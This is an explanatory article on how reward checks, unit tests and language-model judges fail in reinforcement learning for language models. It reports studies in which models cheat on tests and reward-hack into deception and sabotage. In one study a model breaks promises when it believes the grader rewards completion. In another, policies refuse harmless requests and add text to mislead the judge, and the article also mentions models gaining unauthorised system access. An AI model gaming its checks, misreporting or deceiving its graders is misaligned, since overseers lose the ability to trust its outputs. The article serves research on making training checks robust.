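| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
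| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Groups in which every answer gets the same score add nothing to training, and most groups on hard problems are like this. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one. If it solves the problem one time in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a correct answer.

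With a zero-or-one reward, the ideal policy multiplies the original model's odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). At β = 0.001 that factor is e^1000, so the ideal policy solves practically every problem that the original model has any measurable chance of solving. Real training falls short of this because it has to sample a right answer before it can reinforce one.

This makes the starting model very important. DeepSeek notes that its original model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. As the model improves, it sometimes solves problems that it never solved before, and these begin to contribute to training, while others become too easy and stop contributing. A trainer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

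### Right answers rejected and wrong reasoning rewarded

A checker that compares characters will reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". A checker that compares mathematical expressions avoids that mistake, but it may still reject a correct answer that contains words or is outside the box. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) measured how often this happened on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before reinforcement learning, 1.8% of the model's answers had sound reasoning but the wrong format, and 26.6% had errors in reasoning. After training in four different ways, format errors were at most 0.8% and reasoning errors were between 19.6% and 21.6%. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from fewer reasoning errors, though a model with worse formatting at the start could gain more just by learning to use the box.

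To see how errors affect training, suppose the checker rejects a fraction f of right answers and accepts a fraction e of wrong ones, at random. A policy that is right with probability p then has an expected reward of

p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·e = e + p·(1 − f − e)

As long as f and e add up to less than 1, being right more often still raises the reward. Random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful because the policy can learn the pattern. If a checker rejects all fractions, the policy may learn to write decimals, which does little damage. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker can reward only mistakes.

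False acceptances matter most on hard problems. Among rewarded answers, the share that are wrong is

e·(1 − p) / ( e·(1 − p) + p·(1 − f) )

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong rises as the model's success rate falls. That share is 1% when half of the model's attempts are correct, 50% when 1% are correct, and 91% when 0.1% are correct. GRPO gives a lone rewarded answer in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87 whether or not it is correct, so it reinforces a rare checker mistake as strongly as a rare success.

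An answer can also be right for the wrong reason. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A checker that tests only the final answer gives this solution the same reward as a valid one. A random guess is rarely right when the answer is a three-digit number, but it is right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests a model's reasoning by giving a second model the question and the reasoning and having it predict the answer. Rewarding the answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning supports it or affected it. That may not matter to someone who wants only the answer, but it matters if a person has to rely on the explanation, or if a faulty method that happened to work on one problem fails on the next.

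### Programs that pass the tests without doing the job

Unit tests check a program on only a few of its possible inputs. If the tests for a sorting function try three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one will pass, even though it can't sort any other list. A program can also pass by interfering with the tests so that they never run properly. In either case, the policy receives the full reward.

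More thorough tests take longer to run, and reinforcement learning requires running them on every sample. DeepSeek says long evaluation times kept it from applying large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, where R1 improved little on its predecessor.

Researchers measure how often models cheat on tests by giving them tasks that have no honest solution. ImpossibleBench changes the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. A program that follows the instructions will fail, so any pass counts as an exploit. The pass rate is therefore a clear measure of cheating on these tasks, but it doesn't show how often a model would cheat when it could solve the task honestly.

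Models differ a lot in how readily they exploit such flaws. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models exploited flawed tasks in about 25% of cases without being explicitly asked to look for exploits, and Alibaba's Qwen models did so in under 5%. The Qwen model was also slow to learn to exploit tests during reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checks, reports that in one case Llama 3.1 8B did not readily learn to hack even after researchers had primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A policy that never produces an exploit can't learn it from the reward, just as it can't learn from a problem it never solves. A more capable model can therefore exploit flaws that did no harm with a weaker one.

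### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the answer check matters by replacing it with progressively worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | An answer receives 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
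| Ground truth | it is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

The coin toss carried no information about the answers, yet it produced almost three quarters as much improvement as correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, hardly improved with the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the substitutes changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

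Shao and colleagues noticed that this Qwen model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, though it cannot run the code. Code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more after training with any of the substitutes. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

More code can explain only part of the gain. If those two accuracy figures had stayed the same, raising the share of code to 90% would have brought the total to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points. The random reward added 21.4 points, so the answers must also have improved in some other way, or the test must have undercounted right answers at the start.

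In a critique of recent papers on reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many of them, including the one by Shao and colleagues, measured the starting model's score too low. They say training should at least beat what a standard prompt achieves. Shao and colleagues found that the starting model was very sensitive to prompts, and that even a prompt unrelated to mathematics could give it a high score. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding the model for boxing its answer also suggests that how answers are presented accounts for part of the difference.

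In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but only from 0.010 to 0.012. Rare tokens reach the limit sooner, so clipping blocks more of the random updates that would make them more likely. This Qwen model already tended to reason in code, and training made it do so more often, which resembles Choshen and colleagues' peakiness effect.

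Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Training with random rewards often improved the model without clipping and could make it worse with it. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs also improved. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the updates became too large.

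Their explanation is that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already right. Their formula doesn't quite support this. If n answers in a group of G are right, correct rewards would place those answers a total of n(G − n)/G above the group's mean reward. Random rewards lose exactly this amount on average, so the average push towards right answers is zero, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

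Contamination may also explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If a model has memorized many of the problems, training on random rewards may just make it more likely to recall their solutions. Chen and colleagues say that contamination can't account for the gains, but they describe the models behind their improved Llama model as contaminated too, so their comparison doesn't rule contamination out.

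*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt also contributes. The researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and a Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. In their account, the instruction draws out useful behavior, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

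*Checking the Checkers* regards the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The practical advice holds either way. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including a random or incorrect reward as a control. A control run can also help judge ordinary gains. In *Where and What to Reward?*, a model trained with a reward model that never saw a reference answer scored 79.2% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for one trained on checked mathematics answers. A score near 80% is therefore weak evidence that the checks were needed.

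### What exploiting a check does to the rest of the model's behavior

Training a model on one kind of bad behavior, such as cheating on tests, may lead to harmful behavior in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) tested for this in coding environments that the company used for real training.

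According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in these environments. The model learned to exploit them and went on to deceive and attempt sabotage. Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to exploit its tests, but it is weaker evidence of how often a model would find the exploits unaided.

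Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute report a partial replication of the result outside Anthropic in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They published their code, some of the trained models and samples of the models' output, so other researchers can examine the effect directly.

In another Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi et al., August 2026), a model trained on flawed environments misbehaved mainly in situations it took to be graded. That would mean it had learned something other than general malice, and a test made up of ordinary conversations could easily miss the misbehavior.

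A model can earn the same rewards by doing what its developers intend or by doing whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, both kinds of model produce the same outputs and get the same scores, so the update can't favor the first over the second. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, measured it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

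They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and the user prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. Neither style is better, so a difference between the copies' code shows whose preference they follow. If f is the style, the measure is

grader gap = share of f when the grader wants it and the user doesn't − share of f when the user wants it and the grader doesn't

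The gap ranges from 100 percentage points for a model that follows only the grader to −100 for one that follows only the user. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership, and with a fictional European law, in place of the user. If the prompt stated the grader's preference, a capable model might suspect a test, and training on documents avoids this problem.

They applied this to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence trended upward during the run, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so reinforcement learning seems to have increased deference to the grader in particular.

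A further experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to complete the work. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

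The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest. Its behavior changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. In this test, the snapshot kept its promises mostly when it believed that doing so would earn a reward.

Exploiting tests is different from seeking reward. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well under a good grader. But training on exploits can increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit tests, and its grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, reports a much smaller change in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which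 had learned the habit less strongly.

The o3 snapshots aren't the model that OpenAI released, and they come from a single run. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early snapshot more honest, probably because they mention promises and honesty so often. Comparing the two copies removes much of this effect, but the gap between them can only be small when a behavior's rate is close to 0% or 100%. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of task, so a large gap in coding doesn't imply one in ordinary conversation.

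Misconduct during an evaluation does not show that a reward reinforced the behavior, because an evaluation measures a model without updating it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Earlier training may have contributed to these incidents, but establishing that would require comparing models trained with and without the suspected rewards.

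### Better tests, audited environments and changed instructions

The most direct fix is to improve the check. Developers can add test cases, keep some hidden, and stop the model's code from interfering with the program that runs them. They can also confirm that at least one legitimate solution passes every test, and remove the task if none does. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, cutting the share of wrong answers that pass from 1% to 0.1% lowers the share of rewarded answers that are wrong from 50% to 9%.

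*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a training environment that has 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and two known loopholes. The control is a version of the environment with the loopholes closed, and models trained on it don't exploit tests. Real environments are harder to fix because nobody has a complete list of their loopholes.

Audits can look for loopholes before the policy exploits them. *SimHack* (2026) aims to predict, before reinforcement learning begins, when detectable reward hacking will start. Developers can also revise environments after problems appear. Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its production models. It hypothesizes that updated training environments are responsible and offers some evidence, but it could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

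Teaching a model good values first doesn't make a flawed training environment safe. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) put gpt-oss-20b through three stages of character training, which is meant to give a model stable values, before training it in coding environments with exploitable tests. The character training did not prevent reward hacking, because the exploits still earned the highest rewards and reinforcement learning kept making them more likely.

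A less obvious fix is to change the instructions the model receives during training rather than the tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares five versions of these instructions. One asks the model to exploit the tests whenever it can, because this helps the researchers find weaknesses. A milder version says that passing the grading script is the only goal, and a neutral one just describes the exploits. The other two forbid exploits, and one of them adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

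The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible reason is that the reward reinforces exploits whether or not the instructions allow them. When the instructions forbid exploits, training would also reinforce disobedience, which it wouldn't do if the model had permission to use them.

Researchers call the permissive version inoculation prompting. It doesn't fix the tests, so the model can still learn to exploit them. A developer who wants working code still needs a better check. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite later work in which the trained model still generalized in undesirable ways.

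Permission to reward hack also seems to work better as an instruction than as background knowledge. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same protection from emergent misalignment by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. It then ran the reinforcement learning four times to allow for chance differences between runs, and found that the documents did not protect the model.

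## Scores from a language-model judge with a rubric

A language model can score each answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain and avoid. This is an option for tasks such as giving medical advice, where a program can't check whether an answer is accurate, complete and safe. A reward model can also score such advice, but it needs many human comparisons for training and may learn to favor length or formatting.

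*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), in which a language model chose between answers according to a fixed set of written principles and a reward model learned from its choices. Newer systems have a separate rubric for each prompt and use the judge's scores directly as the reward.

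### From a checklist to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested such a system at the data company Scale AI. Let w_j be the weight of criterion j, and let c_j be 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

r(y) = Σ_j w_j·c_j / Σ_j w_j

which always lies between 0 and 1. If the rubric has one criterion, that the answer matches a known solution, this is the verifiable reward used in mathematics.

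One question in their training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows a shortened rubric for this question, applied to two invented answers. The brief answer recommends 150 and explains the risk, while the detailed one works through the formula and recommends 780.

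| Criterion | Weight | Brief, safe answer | Detailed, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation and then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | half |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Says that the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | no | yes |
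| Avoids omitting the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | no |

The weights add up to 5.3. The brief answer scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. The detailed answer scores 0.38 if the judge applies the fourth criterion strictly. If the judge overlooks the second half of that criterion, the score rises to 0.51, and training favors the dangerous answer. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer without an essential point is invalid, but in the weighted sum, missing one lowers the score by only 0.19.

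Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. A judge that recognizes the dangerous dose can then give the detailed answer a low mark whatever else it gets right. This method also takes one request to the judge per answer instead of the roughly seven needed to mark each criterion separately. However, the trainer can't see how the judge weighed the criteria, and with only ten possible marks, more answers in a GRPO group will tie.

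### Do rubrics improve on a plain mark?

The researchers collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both guided by the reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

In one comparison method, the judge gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and in another it compared the answer with the reference. Rubrics with an overall mark gave the best results. Compared with marking without a rubric, they produced relative score gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The weighted sum was less reliable, and a fixed list of general criteria for all questions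 did worse because it missed what each question required.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench results, so the larger gain there may come partly from learning what that judge scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but hardly depends on a judge.

A second experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 for testing, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

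| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain mark | 23.9 |
| Mark by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about eight points, and the two together add twelve. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" marking against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. More usefully, rubrics that a language model wrote using a reference answer did as well as rubrics written by people, which are much more expensive.

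The details of the rubric mattered less. Removing the negative criteria left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The researchers suspect language models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. According to the paper, its negative criteria describe the good behavior, but the original criterion behind the last row of the bicarbonate table begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge could therefore mark it as met when the warning is missing.

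Rubrics also helped judges of every size pick the better of two medical answers, and the smallest judges improved most. The test used about 3,000 pairs, each with one answer approved by doctors and one deliberately made worse. A policy trained on rewards from the smallest judge scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it didn't. With a judge twice that size, rubrics raised the policy's score by only 0.1 points.

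Rubrics can supplement program checks too. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining checked rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. In another study, rubrics penalized faulty steps in mathematical solutions that would have passed a check of the final answer.

### The one-sentence abstract

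A rubric can give full marks to a text that fails the overall task. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write artificial scientific abstracts that resemble real ones without revealing private records. Each prompt listed eight required features, such as the research area and the organism studied. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the model's text and chose a value for each feature from a fixed list, and the reward was the share of values that matched the prompt.

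Training with PPO made the texts match the features more often but also made them much less like real abstracts. One text, a single sentence about memory in fruit fly larvae, scored 8 out of 8, although the abstracts in the dataset average around 300 tokens. The reward checked each feature separately, and none of the eight required a full abstract.

The judge also seems to have filled in missing information. One required feature was that the study relied on cell or animal replicates, but the sentence doesn't mention replicates. A judge that has to choose from a list can pick the most plausible value for a fruit fly experiment, so the policy is rewarded for something it didn't write.

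To prevent this, Hu and colleagues added a second loss that trains the model to imitate good examples. For each prompt, they generated several texts with the model as it was before reinforcement learning and kept the one that matched the most features. They gradually reduced the weight of this loss during training. The features then matched about as often as with PPO alone, and the texts stayed close to real abstracts. A ninth criterion asking for a full abstract might also have stopped the one-sentence texts, but the imitation loss can discourage faults that nobody has listed. Paulus and colleagues' likelihood loss had a similar effect on summaries.

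### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge can accept a reply with no content even when it has a reference answer to compare against. Developers use such judges where an exact match would be too strict, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking as an example. They discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether each answer agreed with a known solution. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them even though many were just stock openings with no solution.

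The researchers then tested ten replies with no content on questions from five datasets. The table shows how often judges accepted these replies, both on average and for the combination of reply and dataset they accepted most often. The last column shows how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with people |
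|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with added empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, gives contentless replies an average reward of about 0.67. A policy therefore gets more reward from such replies than from attempting the problems, unless it can solve more than two thirds of them. A normal accuracy test would not have revealed this flaw, because the judge agreed well with people on ordinary answers.

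To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 generated solutions, labeled it as a wrong answer, and added these examples to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test replies was among them. The table shows that the ordinary examples alone removed most of the problem and the new ones mainly reduced the worst cases. The judge's agreement with people hardly changed.

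Among the Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters offered the best balance of accuracy and resistance, and errors rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question worked much better on school mathematics, where the larger judge's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero. A judge that sees the question may solve the problem itself and compare its own solution with the reference. Hiding the question helped much less on general reasoning, where a judge often needs it to understand the answer.

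### Judges marking their own work

Language models also tend to rate their own answers too highly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this with criteria that a program could check, such as unit tests. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures and those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

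On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. Some of this may not be preference, since a model that overlooks a bug when writing a program may well overlook the same bug when judging it. The effect on training is similar either way, because a policy related to its judge will tend to make mistakes that the judge misses.

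On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias in tests with checkable instructions but didn't remove it. Marking one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than marking all together.

Style seems to be part of the cause. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference when answers from different models shared a style. Hiding which model wrote each answer is not enough to remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing this information hardly changed the bias, and for seven of eight judges the bias persisted without a rubric. All these studies concern evaluation, so they don't measure how much training would increase self-preference.

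### Checking the judge with stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how training against a judge's mistakes affects a policy. They compared several judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and reported the results as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly failed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science | Wrongly failed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
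| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and separately with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel judges rejected.

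With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The share could rise because real improvements run out while random errors continue, but the reward from GPT-4o-mini also kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

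The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the rest, it accepted an answer that was merely related to what the criterion asked for.

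The panel is expensive to run, so the researchers also developed a test that needs no other model. They put the rubric C in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and calculated the average per token of

log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)

This value is usually negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing it. In all four main runs, the value had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them, so a trainer could use it to decide when to stop training.

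### When the rubric itself is the problem

A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

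About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Like ROUGE recall, such rubrics reward added content and rarely penalize false or irrelevant content. As training went on, the answers grew much longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

The length bias of language-model judges can't easily explain these results, since the panel preferred the shorter answers when it had no rubric. But each configuration had only one training run, and no humans compared the final answers. The panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but its overall preferences may still differ from theirs.

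Several groups have tried changing the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. If the criteria have equal weights and the number selected stays the same, the average reward equals that of the full rubric, so dropout can't make up for a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work that writes new criteria during training, which could respond to faults as they appear. To make such remedies easier to compare, Wang, Hao and colleagues give a judge known biases so that they can see when a policy begins to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

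### Judges that reason before they mark

A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a score. OpenAI reported using reasoning models as judges in safety training in 2024. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this approach in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used gpt-oss-120b as the true reward and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to imitate its scores from 0 to 9.

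Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking the reward. Larger judges delayed the hacking, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics from gpt-oss-120b prevented it. The rubrics had raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but this did not make the judge safe to train against.

With reasoning judges, the true reward kept rising too. But the researchers inspected more than 100 examples from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, and in all of them it refused a harmless request and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, slightly below OpenAI's o3. Changing the instructions to gpt-oss-120b to warn against such answers didn't help.

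The deception may have carried over because of how the judges were trained. The successful reasoning judges had first learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, but policies trained with that judge no longer received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also have picked up its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to deceive such a judge could also deceive gpt-oss-120b.
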